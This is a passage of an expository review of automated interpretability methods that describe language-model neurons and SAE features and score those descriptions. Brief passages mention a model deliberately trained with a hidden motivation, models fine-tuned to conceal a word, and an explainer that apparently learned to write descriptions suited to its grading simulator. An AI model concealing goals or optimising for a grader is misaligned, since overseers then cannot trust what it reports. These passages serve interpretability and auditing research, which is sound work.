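Each training example pairs a description with the neuron's true activations. Ideally the descriptions would all be accurate, because a wrong one teaches the simulator to predict activations that the description doesn't imply. For example, if the description "technical terms" were paired with activations that peak at "ab", the simulator would learn a connection that no reader would make. The team lacked accurate descriptions, so they trained in two stages. They first trained a simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions for about 2,100 neurons. They then used it to select the best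 candidates for 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

They improved the explainer in a similar way. For 2,000 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each sign of the activation, and they fine-tuned the explainer to produce the highest-scoring one directly from the exemplars. This is called distillation, because it trains a model to produce in one try what previously took many. The original explainer would have needed about 150 candidates to match the score the fine-tuned one reached with 50.

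The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions in the public database, each again chosen from 25 candidates. The team then used the winning descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train an 8-billion-parameter explainer based on Llama, which scored slightly higher still. Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer* is available under an MIT licence, so other researchers can use it without paying for OpenAI's API.

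Describing all the model's neurons cost $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for the GPUs that ran the simulator, or about $0.046 per neuron for both signs of the activation.

### When one simulator selects and grades

Four people tried the task, and the one with the best scores described 100 randomly chosen neurons for comparison with the automated descriptions. This person, one of the researchers, spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a description after seeing its simulation score. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. But the explainer had 25 tries at each neuron and the person had three on average, so the result is weak evidence about which would write the better description in a single attempt.

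Choosing the highest of 25 scores tends to overstate how good the winning description is, because even equally good descriptions would score differently by luck on a particular set of excerpts. Scoring the winner again on new text removes this bias. When the team did this for 100 neurons using the test set, the average differed from the validation score by only 0.04. The comparison with human descriptions used the test set, but the averages for the whole model used validation scores, so those averages are probably a little high.

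Testing on fresh text does not correct for the simulator's biases, because the same simulator scores the description on both sets. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may have learned links between wording and activations that people would not recognise. The simulator also started as a copy of the subject model, so it contains a slightly altered version of the neuron it has to simulate. If this helps the simulator, the score overstates how much the description conveys to anyone else.

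The team therefore graded the same descriptions with a larger Llama model, prompted but not fine-tuned. The automated descriptions still scored higher on average (0.38 versus 0.34 for the human ones) and on 65 of the 100 neurons, so their lead did not come only from the fine-tuned simulator.

The second simulator may have shared some of the first one's weaknesses. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of an SAE feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that uses it can still get a high correlation, because it correctly predicts the peaks in the strongest excerpts and the random excerpts may not contain "stop" at all.

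Puri and colleagues tested for this kind of error on neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their measures, purity, is high if the neuron's strongest activations all occur on text that fits the description. Many of Transluce's descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% of descriptions by simulation score were only marginally better than the rest on two other measures, and their purity was worse. Low purity can mean that a neuron is polysemantic, but Puri and colleagues' new descriptions of the same neurons had much higher purity, so the low purity was at least partly due to the old descriptions. They suggest that the explainer had learned to write descriptions that suited the simulator. Their own descriptions have a similar weakness, though, because they used *FADE* to improve their prompts before using it to compare the results.

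The same question arises for SAE features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that descriptions from trained explainers can score higher than the reference labels when a simulator grades both. The new descriptions may be better, or they may suit the simulator better, and the simulation score doesn't show which. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which also trains explainers for SAE features, instead tests whether a language model can use the description to write text that activates the feature.

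### Five descriptions from five groups of text

One phrase cannot describe everything a polysemantic neuron responds to, however good the explainer is. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) therefore give each neuron five descriptions in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*.

One method runs the subject model on 512-token excerpts of web text and records the neuron's average activation on each. It samples 1,000 excerpts evenly across the top 1% by activation, so that the sample includes more than the few strongest. Another model converts each excerpt into an embedding, a vector that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. K-means clustering sorts these vectors into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each group, with the active tokens in brackets, and writes one description per group.

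For neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions include quantities and indefinite articles. But the procedure suits some neurons better than others. If a neuron has an activation of 10 at one token of an excerpt and 0 at the other 511, its average is only about 0.02, so the excerpt may not be in the top 1%. The clustering also depends on the topic of the whole excerpt, so a neuron that responds to the letters "ab" would probably get five groups on different topics, and Gemini might describe the topics rather than the letters.

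To score a description, the team had Gemini write ten texts that include the thing described. They then compared the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score, called AUC, is the share of pairs in which the text written for the description has the higher activation, so 0.5 is chance. For 60 neurons from three layers of GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| Descriptions of each neuron | AUC of the best | Average AUC |
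|---|---|---|
| One, by OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One, by PRISM without clustering | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five, by PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Ten, by PRISM | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Five that PRISM had written for other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise that PRISM's best description scores 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's. But PRISM has five chances at a high score and OpenAI's method has one. With five chances, even descriptions of the wrong neurons reach 0.65. The version without clustering makes for a fairer comparison, and its 0.75 suggests that much of the improvement comes from other parts of the method. (With only 60 neurons, the 95% confidence intervals for 0.75 and 0.64 overlap.)

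Using five descriptions instead of one raises the best score by 0.10. This gain could come from having more chances, since even with descriptions of the wrong neurons, the best of five scores 0.13 above the average. Clustering may still find meanings that a single description misses, but neither the best score nor the average measures how much of the neuron's behaviour the five descriptions cover together. Extra descriptions also complicate comparisons between models, because two neurons with five descriptions each have 25 pairs of descriptions that might agree by chance.

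For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.71 and the average was 0.52. A method that also uses the neuron's effect on the output scored 0.55 with one description. On two sets of SAE features, PRISM's best description did no better than that method's. (The AUC formula in the paper counts ties as failures, which may lower the scores of SAE features because they are so often exactly zero.)

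PRISM is also slow. It takes about nine minutes per neuron on one GPU, so describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take nearly eight years.

### Splitting and refining descriptions

*NeuronScope* groups parts of descriptions rather than text excerpts. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions that include every plausible pattern, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the symbol '#' appears in a comment". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar embeddings and keeps the most central one from each group.

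GPT-4o then refines each of these in up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and a simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct selects the best. Unlike OpenAI's revision method, this one gives GPT-4o no activations, so it cannot identify which text caused a low score.

The researchers tested refinement on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three subject models. It raised the average simulation score by about 0.05 in Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma-2-2B, and by about 0.10 in Qwen3-4B. These gains measure only the effect of refinement, because the baseline is the same system without it. The comparison with Transluce's method gives examples but no scores.

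Even the measured gain may be partly luck, because refinement can choose from as many as 40 candidates. The paper defines the score on a validation set, apparently the same data that the simulator used to select candidates. In Transluce's experiment, scoring on new text changed the average score by 0.04, and a drop of that size would remove most of the gain for Llama.

The system produced about five descriptions per neuron for Llama-3.1-8B and two to three for the other models, but this does not mean that Llama's neurons have twice as many meanings. For one neuron in layer 5, the three descriptions are the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so they look like three guesses about one pattern. Transluce's method had produced a single description for this neuron, the names of certain US cities,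 often near a mention of a university.

For another neuron in the same layer, one of the six final descriptions mentions oddly placed or empty double curly brackets. The prompt marks active tokens with such brackets, so the explainer probably treated the markup as part of the text, and refinement did not remove the error. One initial description was about words related to calculation, but none of the six final ones mentions them.

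### Scores from different systems

It would be convenient to rank these methods by their scores, but the scores depend on too many other things:

| Descriptions | Subject model | Measure and model used for grading | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (GPT-4, Summary) | GPT-2 XL | Simulation, prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.12 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Simulation, fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 |
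| The same descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Simulation, prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 |
| *NeuronScope* | Qwen3-4B, layer 5 | Simulation, fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.59 |
| PRISM, best of five | GPT-2 XL | AUC, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 |
| The same descriptions | GPT-2 XL | AUC, Qwen3 32B | 0.58 |

Changing only the simulator lowered the average score of Transluce's descriptions by 0.23, almost four times their lead over the human ones. PRISM's best score fell by even more when a different model wrote the test texts, to a level hard to distinguish from chance. Neither change altered the ranking of the methods. The difference between two methods' scores within one set-up is therefore more informative than either score alone.

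Scores also depend on the choice of neurons. Lee and colleagues selected neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and described them again with GPT-4 and OpenAI's prompt. The new descriptions averaged only 0.23. Selecting neurons for their high scores normally leads to some decline, and OpenAI had also revised its descriptions, but the weaker simulator probably contributed.

The term "simulation score" covers different procedures. OpenAI averaged the possible activation values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave each one, whereas *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of SAE features, has Gemini Flash write the predicted values as text. Transluce has published another simulator, specifically for feature descriptions.

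A fair comparison of two methods has to keep these choices fixed. *SAGE* (2025) compares its descriptions of SAE features with those from Neuronpedia's method, using the same exemplars, explainer and procedure for choosing test sentences.

Comparing two subject models is harder, because the same simulator may predict one model's activations better than the other's. In *NeuronScope*, all four Gemma-2-2B layers scored higher than any layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's neurons may be easier to describe, but the difference could also come from the Llama-based simulator, or from choosing the most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may be simpler in one model than in the other.

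## Descriptions from a neuron's effects or from the model itself

All the methods so far start from text that activates a neuron, so they can describe when it is active but miss its effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a unit that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war in the output. Neither fact describes the unit well alone, but together they suggest that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

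### Reading effects from the weights

A neuron's output is added to the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads and updates. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The first method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, VocabProj, applies this final step to the neuron's output weights v alone:

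w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Ignoring the normalisation, suppose that v is (3, 1) and that the rows of W_U for "war", "trade" and "apple" are (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The three tokens then score 7, 1 and −3, so the neuron promotes "war" and suppresses "apple". GPT-4o mini reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description. For an SAE feature, its direction d replaces v.

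VocabProj ignores what later layers do with the neuron's contribution, which may be why its descriptions captured effects less well in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, includes the later layers. It runs the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each, runs it again with the unit's activation fixed at a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. GPT-4o mini then describes the unit from the 20 tokens at each end of the list ranked by this change. The drawback is that the unit may rarely reach such a high activation on real text.

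Both methods take much less computation than collecting activating text. To describe all the MLP features of Gemma-2-2B, collecting text takes an estimated 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange. But a list of tokens can't easily describe a unit that responds to position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, so two neurons with opposite effects could get the same label.

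### Testing inputs and outputs separately

For the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The unit's activation on a sentence is its highest activation on any token in it. The description passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five sentences than on the other five, however small the difference.

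For the output-based test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the unit's activation fixed at four different levels. This gives 12 short texts. The researchers do the same with two randomly chosen units, and GPT-4o mini has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. The neurons are from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the SAE features are from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

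| Source of the description | Neurons, input test | SAE features, input test | SAE features, output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 85.6 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Activating text, best of many (Transluce) | 89.8 | – | – |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| All three, evidence given to one explainer | 86.2 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| All three, finished descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 39.1 | 55.5 |

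The neurons' higher input scores don't show that neurons are easier to describe. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so an irrelevant description would pass about half the time by chance. An SAE feature is often zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure.

Activating text is clearly the better source for the input test. On the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that VocabProj and TokenChange usually do better, by varying amounts. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, VocabProj scored 56.5% and activating text 49.2%. For the Llama features in the table, VocabProj scored slightly lower than activating text, and for residual-stream features of GPT-2 small, all three methods scored between 42.8% and 44.1%.

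Combining the methods helps, but the best way to combine them depends on the test. Giving one explainer all the evidence raised the input score of the Llama features to 62.7%. Joining the finished descriptions gave the best output score but lowered the input score to 39.1%, well below the score for descriptions based on activating text alone. For neurons, no combination beat Transluce's descriptions on the input test.

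Evidence about what neurons do is also weaker than evidence about what activates them. The best output scores were only about 45–50% for neurons and for SAE features from Gemma's MLP layers, compared with about 66% for residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes their units harder to steer.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13% there was no clear relation. For example, one feature's input description was "references to political events and milestones", while its output description was about days, weeks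 and months. Identical units in two models could therefore appear unrelated if researchers described one model's units by their inputs and the other's by their outputs.

The promoted tokens can also help to describe units that have no exemplars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 SAE features that had not been active on any text in a public database. They tried 1,600 prompts on each feature, built from the descriptions and tokens of the two output methods. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Some of these successes were probably luck, because each feature was tested on so many prompts.

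### What the weights of an SAE feature can show

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) analyses SAE features using only weights, without an explainer or any text. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the feature's direction d. Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix gives the tokens that the feature promotes, as in VocabProj. Multiplying the encoder vector by the model's embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector, gives the tokens likely to activate the feature.

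They call a feature semantic if one of these lists is coherent, meaning that the top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "ice", "cold" and "frozen" among its top tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic when judged by the tokens they promote.

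These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, so they do not measure how many features have a meaning. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer pass each criterion. The share passing all three would be 12.5% if the criteria were independent and 50% if they always agreed.

Still, the coherent lists seem to reflect real effects. A language model that judged the lists without knowing their classification largely agreed with it (Cohen's κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and Deng also switched off semantic features on text that activated them. In 88–100% of comparisons, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than switching off a non-semantic feature of similar size did.

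The choice of weights matters even more when comparing models. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers promote a coherent set of tokens, but over half do in the last layer. Features activated by a coherent set of tokens follow the opposite pattern and are very rare after the first third of the model. Gemma has no such split, because it uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, whereas Llama uses two. A comparison based only on promoted tokens would find many describable features in Gemma's early layers and hardly any in Llama's, although Llama's may be easier to describe by the tokens that activate them.

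Some features also strongly affect which tokens the next layer's attention draws on, an effect that a list of promoted tokens would not reveal. These results are for SAE features only. Liu and Deng note that when OpenAI tried next-token predictions on ordinary neurons, the method generally failed to beat its baseline.

### Models trained to describe their own features

An explainer can also take a feature's direction as input instead of a list of tokens or excerpts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers at Transluce and MIT fine-tuned several models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted each explainer to say what kinds of input activate a direction in a given layer, and replaced one token's embedding in the prompt with that direction. If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from Llama's, a learned linear map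 converts the direction first.

The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of automated descriptions. The team held out 1,550 features, 50 from each layer, and scored the new descriptions in two ways. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description agreed with the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator predicted activations from the description. The team also tested the explainers on full activations (the whole residual-stream vector at a token), which they had not used in training. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

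| Explainer | Agreement with labels | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same as the subject model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
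| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own full activations much better than Qwen3-8B or the far larger Llama-3.1-70B described them. It also learned from fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its final agreement, which was lower than Llama's.

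The explainer does not have to be the same model as the subject to have this advantage, though the paper attributes it to "privileged access". Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did about as well. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when its linear map was pre-trained to convert Llama-3.1-8B's vectors into ones more like the larger model's own. With the pre-trained map, the larger model also matched the subject model's simulation score on SAE features. The advantage seems to depend on how closely the two models' vectors correspond.

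Llama might also just be a better explainer than Qwen. To check this, the team made Qwen3-8B the model being explained in two other tasks. In the first, both models predicted how Qwen's answer would change if an internal activation were replaced with one from a different prompt. Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64.0% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 54.1%. In the second, they predicted the effect of removing a hint from a question, and Qwen was right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. So each model had an advantage in explaining itself.

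The training labels were a weak point. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, and attributed over 40 of the scores to poor Neuronpedia labels and only about 27 to the explainer. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than", but its label described technical terms. The explainer correctly described the feature as responding to comparisons and contrasts.

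The experiment did not test neurons. In early trials with directions from parts of the model other than the residual stream, the explainers struggled to reproduce the descriptions. It is therefore unclear whether a model could learn to describe its own MLP neurons this way.

The results suggest that a single explainer that takes vectors as input would give better descriptions of models whose activations resemble its own. If a Llama-based explainer described both Llama and Qwen, its Qwen descriptions would probably be worse, and some Qwen features would seem to have no counterpart in Llama only because their descriptions were wrong. Giving each model its own explainer avoids this problem, but two explainers may word the same meaning differently. One could describe both models with each explainer and keep only the matches that appear both times.

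An explainer that reads text excerpts does not have to interpret another model's vectors, so these numbers do not show that GPT-4 would favour one family over another. GPT-4 could still have other biases.

### Natural language autoencoders

The explainers above learn from existing labels, so they may also learn the labels' mistakes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels for individual activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models are trained together at Anthropic to form an NLA. The verbalizer receives a residual-stream vector h from the subject model and writes a text about it. The reconstructor predicts h from that text alone. Both start as copies of the subject model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h.

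Training minimises the average squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average.

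The text is therefore meant to preserve the information needed to rebuild the vector, but the objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. When the team started from plain copies of the subject model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both models on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial model helped keep the text readable.

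The team tested whether the content of the texts was related to the model's behaviour. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and made related changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

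They also used NLAs to investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated investigator found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without one. The texts can therefore be useful, but some statements in them are wrong. In the couplet example, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and they recommend looking for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

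A text may also identify a vector without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better than the system did. Chalnev took the high retrieval score mainly as evidence that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

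Another objection is that the verbalizer might just reconstruct the text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on three versions of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version even though the prompt was the same, so the answers could not have come from the prompt alone.

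Each verbalizer is trained for one model, which limits its use for comparisons. But *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested. When the researchers gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, it recovered the concealed word for most of the fine-tuned models. This method describes how two closely related models differ, but it does not match their individual units.

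An NLA describes everything in one vector at one token, whereas a neuron or feature description has to cover many texts. A small informal experiment from 2026 used NLA texts to describe 40 SAE features of Gemma-3-27B. For each feature, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the NLA texts for the five strongest exemplars and wrote a label. Another model then used the label to judge whether other excerpts activated the feature. Its judgments were close to chance, but so were judgments based on labels written from the exemplars themselves.

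The experiment had only 40 labels per method, too few to detect a small difference. It also tested the labels on excerpts ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation, which for at least one feature had little in common with the top five. That feature's three strongest exemplars were about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website, while weaker ones included software release notes and an article about an Indian bandit. A label based on the top exemplars would probably have failed on such excerpts whether the explainer read the original text or the NLA's account of it.

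## Detection, fuzzing and scores earned without reading the description

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, so scoring the millions of features that SAEs produce takes a lot of compute. In July 2024, EleutherAI proposed asking the scorer yes-or-no questions instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed these questions further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and compared them with simulation. The questions take far less compute, but a later analysis found that simple rules can correctly answer most questions of one kind without the description.

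### Yes-or-no questions about excerpts and tokens

In detection, the scorer reads a description and an excerpt and decides whether the excerpt activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether all the marked tokens fit the description. For example, the neuron that is active after commas has the description "words that directly follow a comma". The excerpt "In the end, she agreed" activates it, so the right answer in detection is yes. In fuzzing, the right answer is yes if only "she" is marked and no if only "end" is marked.

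Both tasks use a description to sort text into active and inactive. Paulo and colleagues justify this by the sparsity of SAE features, which are zero at almost every token. Knowing when a feature is active therefore accounts for most of its variation, and its exact strength matters less. The argument is weaker for neurons, which are rarely exactly zero.

The usual score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active items accepted + share of inactive items rejected)

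EleutherAI's detection test used 50 active and 20 inactive excerpts per feature. A scorer that called every excerpt active would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts. They ranked active excerpts by activation strength and took ten from each tenth of the ranking, so weak activations count as much as strong ones, unlike in a top-and-random set.

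With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 excerpts per feature, scoring 100,000 features would cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the scorer processes each excerpt at once and $18,700 if it predicts one token at a time. Closed models generally require the slower version because users cannot see the probabilities these models assign to tokens in the prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the slower version would cost about $219,000, compared with $5,500 for detection.

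Across 800 descriptions of SAE features, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection. This makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on identifying the right token. People also rated how well 81 of the descriptions fitted particular excerpts. Their ratings correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). With so few descriptions, the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. People may also have been lenient towards broad descriptions such as "the word 'stop'", which fit every excerpt that activates the feature.

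The same description can score very differently in detection and fuzzing. One feature of Gemma 2 9B is active on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because", and its description mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection. The scorer recognised "is" as such a verb when the word was marked, but nearly any sentence contains a verb that might fit, so the description was little help in picking out the right sentences. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognise part of a web address, whereas the simulator had to predict which part would activate the feature.

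Neither task tests what a feature does to the model's output. To test this, Paulo and colleagues amplified a feature while the model generated text, then measured whether a second model assigned the feature's description a higher probability given that text. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. Features with low fuzzing scores may therefore be easier to describe by their effects.

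### Lower scores for neurons

Paulo and colleagues also tried the two tasks on neurons. They counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 most active at a given token. The table gives median balanced accuracy.

| Units described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE features (131,000) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features (residual stream) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
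| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Features of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| SAE features with randomly chosen descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The Llama neurons scored no better than the features of an SAE that had never been trained. The scores fell slightly further when the researchers counted the 256 most active neurons instead of the top 32. But this doesn't show that Llama's neurons lack describable patterns. Transluce's descriptions of neurons in the chat version of the same model had an average simulation score of 0.61, though they were tested mostly on text that strongly activated the neurons. The yes-or-no tasks suit units that are usually off, and any cut-off for counting a neuron as active is partly arbitrary.

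The scores for features may be too high, because the inactive excerpts are usually random. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random excerpt rarely resembles the text that activates them, and even a vague description is enough to reject it. EleutherAI tried a harder test in which a model wrote ten new texts from each description. A significant fraction of the descriptions did not yield text that activated the feature, although the model that wrote the texts may have been part of the reason.

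EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing also had harder inactive items, with the wrong marks placed in excerpts that did activate the feature, so the scorer could not use the topic to reject them. EleutherAI reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples" of this kind. The fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia put the wrong marks in inactive excerpts instead, which the scorer may be able to reject by topic alone.

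### Rules that ignore the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined several public sets of test items to see how much of a score one could get from the way the test is constructed, without reading either the description or the text. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Chen plans to release the code on publication.

The largest set comes from Neuronpedia and covers 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small. It contains 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. A typical run has 20 active and five inactive excerpts.

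Neuronpedia's software cuts each active excerpt to 17 tokens, with the strongest activation in the middle. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the strongest, so the ninth (middle) token is almost always marked. An inactive excerpt has no peak, so the software chooses which tokens to mark with a random number generator. But it restarts the generator from the same seed each time, so it picks the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

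A scorer can therefore ignore the description and answer yes whenever the ninth token is marked. This rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model scorers average 0.838 (0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama).

A scorer can also infer the answer from the number of marks. In each inactive excerpt, the software marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average active excerpt, rounded up. In active excerpts, it marks only tokens above the 30% threshold. Inactive excerpts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that answers yes unless the excerpt has the number of marks used for inactive ones scores 0.969.

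The stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the current code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. The stored activations determine the marks in active excerpts and the number of marks in inactive ones. Only the positions in inactive excerpts depend on the inferred seed. If those positions had been random, the centre rule would score 0.880 on average, still ahead of the scorers' 0.838, but it would win in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule would be unaffected.

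Similar rules work on other data, although the details differ:

| Fuzzing items | Rule for answering yes | Balanced accuracy of rule | Balanced accuracy of scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The number of marks is not the one used for inactive excerpts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | The centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
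| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | The number of marks is not the one used for inactive excerpts | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software | One particular token has no mark | 0.978 | – |
| EleutherAI's current software | The number of marks is not the one used for inactive excerpts | 0.944 | – |

The Gemma excerpts are longer and their peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule fails on them but the counting rule still works. This set has only 27 runs on 12 features. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, no longer centres excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive ones. Chen also found that the explainer has already seen ten of the 50 active excerpts that delphi uses to test a description. Detection items have no marks, so none of these rules apply to them.

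### Predicting the excerpt instead of the token

Those results are all for SAE features. Chen tested 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release. The scoring text for each neuron is a top-and-random set, and the files list the neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Chen predicted an activation of 1 at every token of those five excerpts and 0 everywhere else. These predictions had an average simulation score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this shortcut, and Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data. Still, the result shows that a prediction with no information about individual tokens can beat GPT-4's score.

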